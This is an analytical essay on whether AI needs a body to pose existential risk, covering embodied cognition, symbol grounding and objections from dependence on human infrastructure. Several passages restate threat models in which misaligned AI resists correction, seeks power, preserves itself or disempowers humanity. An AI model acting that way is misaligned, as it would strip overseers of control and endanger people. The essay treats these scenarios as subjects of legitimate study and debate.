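# Does artificial intelligence need a body to be an existential danger?

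## What it means to say that AI cannot be dangerous without a body

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause such a catastrophe. Many people doubt that they could, and some doubt it because AI systems have no bodies. Such a sceptic might argue that minds belong to creatures that move around in a world that can hurt them. On this view, a program does not move around and nothing hurts it, so it will never understand or want things in the way that would make it dangerous. Even if it did, the sceptic might add, it would still have no hands, and somebody could switch off the computer it runs on.

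The programmer Maciej Cegłowski raised both complaints in a 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence*, published on his website Idle Words. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking, though far more intelligent than his cat, could not get it into a carrier if it did not want to go. An AI would start out in a similar position, "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He later argued that intelligent creatures begin helpless and need years of contact with the world and with other people, and that an AI would need a long childhood too. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the talk in June.

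Cegłowski's objections about Hawking's cat and the long childhood are separate, although he made them in the same talk. He uses the cat to argue that an AI might lack power even if it were intelligent, and the childhood to argue that it might not become intelligent quickly.

### The argument for existential risk, in steps

The argument that these objections have to stop comes in many versions. Most of them share four steps.

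1. People build AI systems that are very capable and can plan and act over long stretches.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests.
3. Those systems gain the means to prevail over the people who oppose them.
4. The loss is permanent: humanity dies out, or never regains control of its future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a well-known version of this argument with six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates to criticise it. Carlsmith divides step 1 into a claim that powerful systems will become feasible by 2070 and a claim that people will have strong incentives to build them. He divides step 2 into a claim that it is much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy, and a claim that some systems with wrong goals will seek power over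 people. The last two premises are that this power-seeking scales up to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it. So if p1 to p4 are the probabilities of the four steps above, each given the steps before it, the probability that all four hold is p1 × p2 × p3 × p4, and a critic can show that this route to catastrophe is very unlikely by showing that any one factor is close to zero.

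*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning for step 2. Developers find it hard to specify what they want from a system, so its goals may differ from theirs, which researchers call misalignment. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources. Systems with very different goals may therefore all resist correction and gather resources. If such a system is also far better than people at planning and persuasion, people may be unable to take back control.

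None of this requires the system to be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that it does as a common misconception.

Thorstad criticizes the argument without mentioning bodies. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he cares about other things too. The argument depends on AI systems seeking power to a catastrophic degree, and he finds that nobody has shown they would. The claim that AI needs a body to be dangerous is therefore one of several objections, and evidence can bear on it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes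 and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The debate about bodies likewise involves a causal question, whether dangerous intelligence needs a body, and a forecast of whether machines will get one.

### Four things that "body" can mean

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. For the largest models, that hardware is in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own cooling and power supply. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or messages. Most current agents are built around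 a language model.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes an imaginary agent that is a good test case for what counts as having a body. The agent is a language model on a server in a data centre. It keeps files as a form of memory, writes code to make its own tools, and moves around the internet. A cooperative human gives it a goal, such as earning a set sum of money by a deadline. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as code fixes or small utilities, compares the income from each, and does more of what pays. When it cannot do a step itself, such as an identity check or a bank transfer, it asks the human to do it.

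An AI system has hardware: chips, buildings, cooling and electricity. Some people would say that this gives every computer a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that a program's behaviour follows from its internal logic and does not depend on the machine's physical form. The same agent could run on hardware in a different building.

The agent also has a *perception-action loop*, a cycle in which a system acts, observes the result and adjusts. The agent offers a service, sees that nobody buys it, and tries another. Ma and Narayanan define an agent by this loop and hold that it can run entirely on data. A language model that answers one question and stops has hardly any loop, so some of the disagreement comes from people having different systems in mind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls current language models disembodied because they take in and produce symbols, and have contact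 with the physical world only through descriptions that people supply. This fits a model answering questions better than it fits the agent, because files and websites respond to the agent's actions without anybody describing them to it, though they are still not the physical world.

The agent lacks a *robot body*, meaning the sensors and moving parts that a machine uses to perceive and act in physical space. Engineers usually mean this when they talk about a body. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts systems that can learn and act in the physical world with "virtual AI", and the agent is plainly virtual.

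The agent also lacks a *living body*, one that must regulate and rebuild itself to stay alive. The theories that Ma and Narayanan discuss include Antonio Damasio's, which ties reason to the regulation of the body's internal state, and that of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that living is itself a process of cognition. The agent does not maintain itself as an organism does. When a fan in the data centre fails, a technician replaces it, and the program plays no part in the repair.

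So the agent has hardware and a loop, but neither a robot body nor a living one. Writers rarely say which of these they mean by a body, so two people can agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether it is embodied. Ma and Narayanan, for example, reserve "embodiment" for spatial presence in the physical world, while other researchers they cite accept "virtual embodiment", in which a program learns inside a simulation of physics.

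### The argument from mind

The first half of the sceptic's claim, written as premises and a conclusion, looks like this.

1. Intelligence and purposes of the kind that could threaten humanity require a body.
2. AI systems have no body and will not get one.
3. Therefore AI systems will not be intelligent or purposeful enough to threaten humanity.

Premise 1 draws on embodied cognition, a family of theories on which thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself faster and faster. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, quotes his objection to the idea of a "brain in jar" whose intelligence could grow without limit whatever its situation. Chollet's own summary, reproduced in Crivello's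 *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, which makes the body one requirement among several.

Other sceptics focus on whether AI can have purposes of its own. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that the worry confuses real advances in one part of AI with the far larger task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Brooks doesn't mention bodies in this remark, but a defender of premise 1 would add that volition, the capacity to want things, requires a body.

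If an AI needs a body to be capable, the risk argument fails at step 1, because nobody can build the very capable systems without one. If it needs a body only to have purposes, step 1 may hold, since people might build an excellent problem-solver that wants nothing, and the argument fails at step 2 instead.

The conclusion follows only if "body" means the same thing in both premises. Premise 2 is false of every AI system if "body" means hardware, and false of agents if it means a perception-action loop. A defender of the argument must therefore mean a robot body or a living body. If the defender means a robot body, premise 2 becomes a bold forecast, because engineers already build robots and put AI models in them, and Perlo and colleagues describe the field as advancing rapidly. If the defender means a living body, premise 2 seems much more plausible, and the argument depends almost entirely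 on premise 1.

### The argument from dependence

The second half of the claim takes nothing from theories of mind.

1. An AI system can run, and can affect anything outside itself, only through hardware, electricity and people.
2. People control the hardware and the electricity, and they decide whether to cooperate.
3. People would notice a dangerous system and would withdraw these things before the harm became permanent.
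4. Therefore people can stop a dangerous AI system, however intelligent it is.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a closely related argument from the popular press and call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down, and that they could step in at any of these points. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the last point in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (By 2023 he regarded AI as an existential risk, mostly because of what malicious people might do with it.) Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one. This concerns the first checkpoint, the human choice to build the machine,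 and would apply equally to a machine with a body.

The argument from dependence blocks step 3, in which the system gains the means to prevail. If people can always intervene in time, it also blocks step 4, because they can still stop the system and rebuild after whatever damage it has done. Blake Richards and co-authors, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, argue that a superintelligence would recognize that it needs people to supply its energy and chips, and so would "seek to *preserve* humanity", much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. On this version, people don't have to intervene, because the system has its own reason to keep them alive even if its goals conflict with theirs.

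The word "body" has nearly opposite roles in the two arguments. In the argument from mind, AI is limited because it lacks a body, while in the argument from dependence it is limited mostly by the body it has, which is hardware that belongs to somebody else and needs constant supply. The arguments are also logically independent. A sceptic can accept that AI could become arbitrarily intelligent and still think its dependence on people keeps it safe, or can expect machines to escape human control of the power supply and still deny that they will ever have minds worth fearing.

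So an answer to one may not answer the other. Ma and Narayanan argue only about intelligence, and they assume abundant computation and energy for their money-making agent, which a defender of the argument from dependence would not grant. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) respond to the objection "AI Has No Body" by pointing out that a robotic body is only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, organisations and human operators. This answers someone who thinks that a program cannot reach the physical world, but someone who thinks that a program cannot have purposes could agree with all of it.

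### Three outcomes

The sceptic claims that AI without a body could not cause an existential catastrophe, so the claim depends on what counts as one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Swoboda and colleagues confine existential risk to extinction, but Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent disempowerment. Extinction, collapse and loss of control therefore need separate treatment here.

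*Extinction* means that no human beings remain. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people survive, perhaps in large numbers and prosperity, but permanently lose the ability to decide how the world is run. A *recoverable disaster* may kill a great many people and wreck institutions, but it is not an existential catastrophe because the survivors can still rebuild and govern themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki add a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild, which is also a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

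Extinction is the hardest outcome to explain. People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroyed every government would still need some further way to kill everyone else. Disempowerment can happen without an attack or robots. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they have no realistic way to take the decisions back.

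They also give an identity that keeps the routes apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E any of the permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all of those outcomes once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The formula separates the risk into terms without estimating them, but it shows which term depends on whether people would switch the AI off. If people would notice an attack and cut the power, then C is less likely or Q is higher, and the first term shrinks. The second term, which includes the gradual loss of control, does not change.

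If an AI system needs people to run power stations and make chips, it is not self-sufficient, meaning it could not keep running and multiplying if every human died. Killing everyone would therefore end the system too. A system that planned for its own survival would have a strong reason to avoid human extinction, but this would give it no reason to leave people in charge, because people could keep the power stations running without deciding how the power is used. A system that did not plan for its own survival, or misjudged what it needed, might still cause human extinction and end itself as well.

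The argument from mind has other gaps. Even if no program without a body ever has purposes of its own, people could still use one for theirs. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse and accidents as a separate pathway to extinction, alongside the one in which AI pursues goals against human interests. Their example is work that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, in which an AI system for designing medicines generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents after researchers redirected it to that task. The system had no purposes of its own, and a person who meant to use such a list would supply both the intention and the physical work.

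## Whether intelligence requires a body

The argument from mind rests on the premise that dangerous intelligence requires a body. Philosophers, roboticists and psychologists have defended similar ideas for about eighty years, mostly against the view that the mind is a calculator the body carries around. Several of them made claims much too weak to support the premise.

### Typists, robots and kittens

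The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty pointed out in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that a practised typist can type a word without being able to say where its letters are on the keyboard. He described this as knowledge in the hands. An experienced organist can also be ready to perform on an unfamiliar organ, with more keyboards and the stops in different places, after about an hour. That is too short to build a new reflex for every key and stop, and the organist does not memorise a plan of the instrument either. Merleau-Ponty concluded that bodily skill is itself a kind of understanding. He based this on close description of experience and case studies of people with brain injuries.

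In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to AI on the grounds that human intelligence depends on having a body. AI researchers at the time wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and after early successes with puzzles and games, their progress on translation and pattern recognition had slowed. Dreyfus thought the rules were the problem, because a program would need another rule to determine when each rule applies, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because their skills and needs make some things in a situation stand out as important. *Towards a Hierarchical Model of Consciousness, Intelligence, Mind and Body* reports his view that people differ from programmed machines in having a self-moving body involved in the world, not in having a soul. Today's language models learn from examples and don't depend on hand-written rules, so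 the regress doesn't threaten them in the same way, but Dreyfus's point about needs still applies.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from both engineering and evolution in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). His group built robots in layers. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it pick out distant places and head for them. The robots had no central model of the world, because they could check the world itself through their sensors. Brooks also pointed out that life took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, but only a tiny fraction of that time to get from there to language and reasoning. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part and that reasoning comes fairly easily afterwards. Ma and Narayanan read him as holding that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that everything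 else makes it more efficient. His robots worked, but at tasks that an insect can manage. The evolutionary argument is about which order suited evolution, and engineers may be able to take the steps in a different order.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind*, published the same year. They argued that a living thing's own activity determines what kind of world it perceives, and denied that its mind builds an internal picture of a ready-made world. They called their account "enaction", which gave enactivism its name. As evidence, they cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see light only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked around, each harnessed to a carriage carrying another kitten, so that both saw much the same things. After a few weeks the walkers behaved normally, while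 the riders bumped into objects and fell over edges as if they were blind.

The experiment is good evidence that kittens, and probably people, need to move themselves to learn to see. It doesn't show that every system that recognises objects must have learned this way, since image-recognition programs learn from photographs without moving.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applies these ideas most directly to modern AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The fourth of the four fallacies that she says make AI researchers overconfident is that intelligence is all in the brain. She traces it to a model of the mind in which the body only supplies inputs and carries out outputs, and to the physical symbol system hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that something like a digital computer has everything it needs for general intelligence. One of her examples, on which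 she comments "No body needed!", is an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote the six-premise risk argument. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough to match the human brain on tasks, given the right software.

Mitchell cites neuroscientists who have found rich links between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control sensing and movement. She also cites psychologists and linguists who argue that many abstract concepts rest on physical ones, partly because everyday language is full of bodily metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea. She uses this evidence against Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, who imagine superintelligent machines with arbitrary goals, because she doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotions, desires and common sense. But *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*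 (2021), the report of a workshop at which she spoke, gives a milder version of the fallacy. In that version, the brain alone is responsible for intelligence, but scientists will find intelligence hard to understand unless they treat the brain as part of a body in an environment. This is advice about how to study intelligence, so someone who expects disembodied AI to succeed could accept it.

### What evidence about people can establish

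These authors give support to four claims of very different strength.

1. The body shaped human thought.
2. A body is the easiest route to intelligence.
3. The body is part of human thinking, so that thinking partly consists of what the body does.
4. No mind of any kind is possible without a body.

The kittens support claim 1, and the organist perhaps claim 3. Brooks's evolutionary argument supports claim 2, and Mitchell's evidence supports claims 1 and 3. Someone could accept all three claims and still expect a program to become dangerously intelligent. If the body shaped human thought, a program might still learn much of it from what people have written. If a body is the easiest route to intelligence, AI without one will take longer or cost more to build. If the body is part of human thinking, a machine might still think in some other way. Only claim 4 rules out an intelligent program without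 a body, and only if "mind" includes the ability to solve problems and make plans. A program that could do those things without feeling or understanding anything might still be dangerous.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, distinguishes the thesis that *some* thinking consists partly of bodily processes from the thesis that *all* of it does, and claims about human beings from claims about every possible thinker. Claim 4 goes further than the others because it needs all thinking, in every possible thinker, to consist partly of bodily processes. Chalmers reports that even for humans, recent reviews find the thesis about some thinking much more plausible than the thesis about all of it. Human thinking seems to use some representations tied to a particular sense and others tied to none, and in abstract domains such as mathematics the evidence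 strongly favours the second kind.

Even if the reviews had found that all human thinking is bodily, there would still be a sampling problem. Every intelligent creature that psychologists have studied has a body, so their studies can't separate what intelligence requires from what intelligent animals happen to share. Ma and Narayanan make this objection to theories that tie intelligence to life. It also applies to Pothos and Widdows (2025), who ask in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* what lies behind achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories. They conclude that, besides language, these need invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that chatbots now fall short only in embodiment and, apparently, awareness. Their comparison of people with other animals is informative about language, because other animals lack complex language, but it can't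 test whether embodiment is necessary, because all the animals have bodies.

Evidence about people could in principle apply to machines too if it revealed the mechanism of thinking. Since chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else doesn't count as water. Chalmers considers whether scientists might similarly discover that all human thinking consists of some underlying state, T, which requires senses or a body. A machine without T would then not be thinking but doing something superficially similar, which he calls "schminking". He finds no convincing candidate for T, and adds that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks.

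The second remark matters a great deal for existential risk, because a plan for bringing down a power grid works just as well if a program arrives at it by schminking instead of thinking. A defender of the argument from mind therefore has to show that a machine without T could not perform well enough to be dangerous, and finding T in people would not show that.

Some of Mitchell's critics think her evidence has no bearing on what machines can do. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a post on an AI risk forum, accepts embodied cognition as a reasonable theory of humans but takes it to mean only that the body does some extra computing. A machine might then need 2, 10 or even 100 times more computing power than the brain alone, which the reviewer thinks would make no difference in the long run. This fits the evidence poorly, because the kittens that rode in the carriage lacked the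 experience of moving and seeing the result, not computing power.

A commenter on the review explains better why a body helps. An AI learning how a child's blocks behave could watch thousands of hours of video, or it could use a pair of robot hands to push a block and compare the result with what happens when it does something else or nothing. Only the AI's action changes, so the comparison shows what effect the action has. The commenter thinks an AI that uses tools will need this sort of practice, but adds that an accurate simulation would also do. The argument is therefore a version of claim 2 that does not require a physical robot.

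### How symbols get their meaning

Another argument for bodies is based on meaning rather than on a survey of intelligent creatures. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". For example, the figures on a pocket calculator's screen mean something to the person reading them but nothing to the calculator.

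In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) retell Harnad's best-known example, in which a system has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. When it looks up the word for "lemon", it finds the characters for "sour", "yellow" and "fruit", and looking those up leads only to more characters. It can go on like this forever and learn which characters appear near which others, without ever learning that any of them has to do with lemons. But a person who had tasted sour things and seen yellow ones, and who knew the Chinese words for them, could learn the word for "lemon" from its definition without ever having seen one.

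So a dictionary is useful to someone who already knows enough of the words in some other way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) holds that this other way is almost certainly the ability to pick out, through the senses and action, the things the words refer to. The paper then examines how many words must be known this way before definitions can supply the rest. This is an important concession to systems that learn from text, because not every word needs its own connection to the senses.

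People who think AI needs a body rely on the argument that symbols need grounding, grounding comes from sensing and acting, and sensing and acting take a body. But the argument requires only a modest body. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes Harnad's proposal that meaning requires two kinds of representation that are not symbols. One kind preserves how things look, sound or feel, and the other picks out the features that all members of a category share. A machine with a camera and a trained neural network might have both, and the proposal doesn't require the machine to be alive.

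Mollo and Millière also note that Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate discrete symbols by rule, and that he expected to solve the problem by combining such programs with neural networks. A language model is itself a neural network and turns words into long lists of numbers called vectors, so researchers disagree about whether it has the same problem. According to Ma and Narayanan, the most commonly accepted view is that text alone cannot supply meaning, a view they associate with the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They count Mollo and Millière among the dissenters, who think that a model trained only on text can acquire meanings that connect to things other than words.

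### Whether thought needs senses

Chalmers disputes the argument differently. He leaves open whether language models think and asks whether lacking senses would prevent them from thinking. He argues against the thesis that anything that thinks must at some time have had the capacity to sense. He defines "sense" broadly, so that inputs from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation would each be enough, and he includes the sense of one's own body. The thesis therefore covers the views of many people who think that all thought is grounded in the body, and he says that his arguments work equally well against those who ground it in movement.

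Chalmers needs only one possible counterexample to refute the thesis. He proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. Avicenna imagined an earlier version of the idea in the eleventh century. He described a man created all at once, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not feel each other, and thought this man would still affirm that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system that has no inputs and thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

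Chalmers then argues that such a system is conceivable, at least at first sight, and that anything conceivable at first sight is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers the likely reasons, including the hidden state T and the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". He finds that none of them rules the system out. He calls the result far from conclusive, and an enactivist could reply that people can easily imagine things that turn out to be impossible.

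A pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red", "loud" or "painful" mean, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could grasp structure, such as logic, mathematics, causes, and scientific hypotheses stated in abstract terms. Chalmers then turns to language models, which, unlike a pure thinker, receive text. A being that reads "Obama is from Hawaii" and many similar sentences could come to think about Obama, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that began partly with Obama himself. People learn about most public figures in the same way.

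The limits that Chalmers describes do little to support scepticism about existential risk. A system that doesn't know what red looks like or how a bicycle feels might still know a lot of chemistry, and it could find flaws in software. But showing that a pure thinker is possible doesn't show that anyone can build one, or how. Chalmers thinks that a human being with no senses from birth would very likely never learn to think. His argument removes an objection in principle to intelligence without a body, but it doesn't change the case for or against claim 2.

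### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept more of Harnad's argument than Chalmers does. They agree that intelligence requires grounding, and deny only that grounding requires a body. They define grounding as assigning consistent, causal values to symbols, based on things in a reality outside the symbols. For software, that reality could be a file system or a market. When an agent runs code that fails, the failure depends on how the computer works, not on what the agent predicted.

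Their argument breaks intelligence down into four properties and asks what each one needs.

- *Motivation* is a drive towards some states over others. A system that only predicts symbols has no reason to rank one above another, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. This requires grounding.
- *Prediction* requires neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistical patterns alone.
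- *Understanding causes* requires a perception-action loop in an environment with consistent rules, so that the agent can learn which changes were its own doing. The environment can be digital.
- *Learning from experience* requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, which again takes grounding, and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error did this without a body.

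They compare this list with five well-known definitions of intelligence, including François Chollet's, and argue that a system with all four properties would satisfy all five. Since none of the properties requires a body, they conclude that intelligence doesn't either.

The conclusion depends heavily on the definitions, as Ma and Narayanan admit in their list of limitations. An enactivist would object to equating embodiment with spatial presence, because a parked car is present in space and nobody thinks this gives it a mind. The kind of body that matters to an enactivist is one that keeps itself alive.

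The definition of motivation is open to a similar objection. Ma and Narayanan count a system as motivated if it has a ranking of states and a directive to move towards the better ones, even if a person supplied both. An embodiment theorist would say that the ranking is the person's motivation and the program only carries it out, much as Harnad said that the meaning of ungrounded symbols belongs to the people who read them. Ma and Narayanan also set aside emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of *human* intelligence. The theorist would say that they found no need for a body because they had excluded the parts of intelligence that need one.

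I don't think the objection rescues the argument from mind, at least where capability is concerned.

Ma and Narayanan say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could count as intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. People who worry about AI have this kind of algorithm in mind, though an embodiment theorist may refuse to call it intelligent. The embodiment objection is stronger against the idea that AI could have purposes of its own.

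Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that digital data contains too little information to convey the physical world. They cite a theorem from signal processing, which states that a continuous signal can be rebuilt without loss from separate samples taken at twice its highest frequency. Being digital is therefore not an obstacle in itself. However, the theorem covers only recorded signals, and much of a carpenter's manual skill has never been recorded. Ma and Narayanan concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, and that AI will probably arise first in embodied form. They reject claim 4 and mostly accept claim 2.

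### What a moving body adds

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that putting an AI model into a robot would not supply what the model might lack without a body. They see no difference in principle between choosing the next movement of an arm and choosing the next word of a sentence. In their view, both involve selecting an action, and each is useful for its own kind of problem.

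They consider the reply that a robot, unlike a program trained on a fixed set of data, chooses what it will observe next. They accept that this may help it learn about causes faster. But a program with a large enough set of the right observations could learn the same things, so the robot's advantage is efficiency. The robot's designers have also decided in advance what it can sense and how it can move. A robot with light sensors will not turn them into smoke detectors, even if that would be useful.

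Over generations, organisms have evolved eyes and ears that nobody designed, and each organism constantly rebuilds the body it senses with. Beaulieu and Kriegman think "embodiment" should mean taking part in making and maintaining one's own body, under a real threat of falling apart. They contrast this with a phone, which you can program to beep more urgently as its battery runs down. Nothing is at stake for the phone, because it will work just as well if you charge it tomorrow. They call today's robots "glamour muscles" because the robots copy the look of a living body while people do all the work of building and repairing them.

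They describe one machine that came closer. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing current through it, and supplied more energy to the threads whose output responded to sound. These threads kept growing, and the device became sensitive to vibration, although he had not built that sensitivity into any component. On their view, then, a program that never moves could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

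This weakens the argument from mind as applied to robot bodies, because a robot body would contribute only practice at physical tasks. It also doesn't establish claim 4, because Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that living embodiment would make machines more flexible but don't deny that machines without it can do a great deal. Their example of a fixed limit is that no existing language model will commit itself to anything other than language unless experts modify it. But language includes computer code and instructions to people, so an agent confined to language can still do many different things.

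### If dangerous AI needs a body, people can build one

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao uses embodiment to argue against the special fear of a superintelligent agent with plans of its own. He accepts that AI brings ordinary engineering risks, such as killer drones and failing autopilots. But he thinks words such as "intelligence" and "intention" make sense only for something that has experiences, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be it, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. In his view, those experiences must also fit together as experience of a world, with a self distinct from everything else.

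Rao thinks that two conditions help to produce it. One is situatedness, which means having a boundary and a position in space and time. The other is embodiment, which means being made of matter that one cares about and tries to protect or extend. A child has both, and grows up among real objects that behave consistently. A language model has a heap of text and images from the internet, which Rao says is not about anything in the way a child's visual field is about the world. He thinks such a model has, at most, a kind of dream. In his view, building a powerful agent would have to start with structured, worldlike experience, for instance by putting the AI in a robot. He thinks the chance of this leading to a real alignment problem is about the same as the chance of discovering that ghosts exist.

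Rao gives reasons to doubt that a language model has a coherent inner life, but the case for existential risk needs a system that plans and acts effectively, and he doesn't show that this requires an inner life. His claim about internet data is also too strong if Chalmers is right about words. Text about Obama exists partly because of what Obama did, which gives a model an indirect connection to him.

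The best-known reply to Rao is a comment under his essay, copied there from the forum LessWrong. The commenter grants him all of this and supposes that AI with robot bodies could become as capable as people at planning, inventing and getting things done. The commenter then asks whether Rao believes that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. The commenter disagrees with the first because "never" is a very long time, with the second because nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and with the third because these systems could eventually run much faster than a human brain and copy themselves in huge numbers.

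The reply works well against any version of the thesis in which a robot body is enough. If dangerous AI needs arms and cameras, people have plenty of commercial reasons to supply them. The need for a body would then delay the danger without removing it. The delay could be long, because robots are expensive, break, and gather experience only in real time. It could also be valuable by giving people more time to work on safety. But a delay does not support the conclusion of the argument from mind, which is that AI *will not* become dangerous.

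A body might also be necessary only for learning. Chalmers argues against the thesis that a thinker must *have had* senses, but that thesis still allows a being to lose its senses and keep thinking. If an AI learned about the world in a robot, its weights could be copied onto servers and run without the robot. The long childhood that Cegłowski describes therefore seems less of an obstacle, because thousands of copies could use what one machine learned.

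The reply works only partly against Dreyfus, who thought that people find their way around a situation because they have needs. A robot with excellent hands may not need anything. The reply is weaker still against enactivists and anyone who accepts Beaulieu and Kriegman's account of embodiment. If intelligence requires a body that keeps itself alive, then humanoid robots that technicians charge and repair are no closer to meeting that requirement than a program in a data centre, however many are built. Beaulieu and Kriegman mention small machines made of living tissue and robots that reattach broken parts, and find that these mostly endure what their surroundings do to them and do not actively keep themselves going. So on the living-body version, the second premise of the argument from mind, that AI will not get a body, is fairly safe for now.

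Even if intelligence requires a body, that doesn't make AI safe forever. Beaulieu and Kriegman want engineers to build machines that maintain themselves, using Pask's device as a model. A machine that actively resisted its own destruction would not be reassuring either.

The living-body version still needs an argument for its first premise, that dangerous intelligence requires such a body. The usual evidence is that all intelligent beings have been organisms, which has the same sampling problem as before. Ma and Narayanan suggest instead that creatures became intelligent because staying alive in a constantly changing world is a hard, lifelong goal. If so, a digital goal that was hard enough, in a rich enough environment, might have the same effect. Enactivists would answer that a program, unlike an organism trying to stay alive, has no stake in anything. That may well be true, but it is a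 reason to doubt that a program can *want* things, not that it can solve problems.

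## What AI systems without bodies have achieved, and where they fail

If solving problems required a body, systems trained mostly on text should fail in predictable ways. They should lack common sense, which people acquire by living among objects and other people. They should confuse correlation with causation, because they have never acted on objects and observed the results. They should also do badly in unfamiliar environments where they have to learn by acting, and in long tasks, where small misunderstandings accumulate. Success at any of these counts directly against the premise that capability requires a body, but failure would not prove that the lack of a body was the cause, since systems can fail for other reasons.

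### Common sense and causes

New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* gives a popular version of the first prediction. People know what an apple is because they have held, dropped, bruised and eaten apples, and that knowledge is hard to teach to a model that has seen only text or pixels.

Psychologists have a standard test for one part of common sense, the understanding that other people can be wrong. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. Children usually start to answer correctly between the ages of three and four. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, published in July 2026, the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi reviews the evidence on whether language models have this understanding. A 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 models did at least as well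 as people on most tests of this kind. In the same year, Shapira and colleagues found that models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions to cause errors. Bakshi concludes that the evidence doesn't support a clear yes or a clear no.

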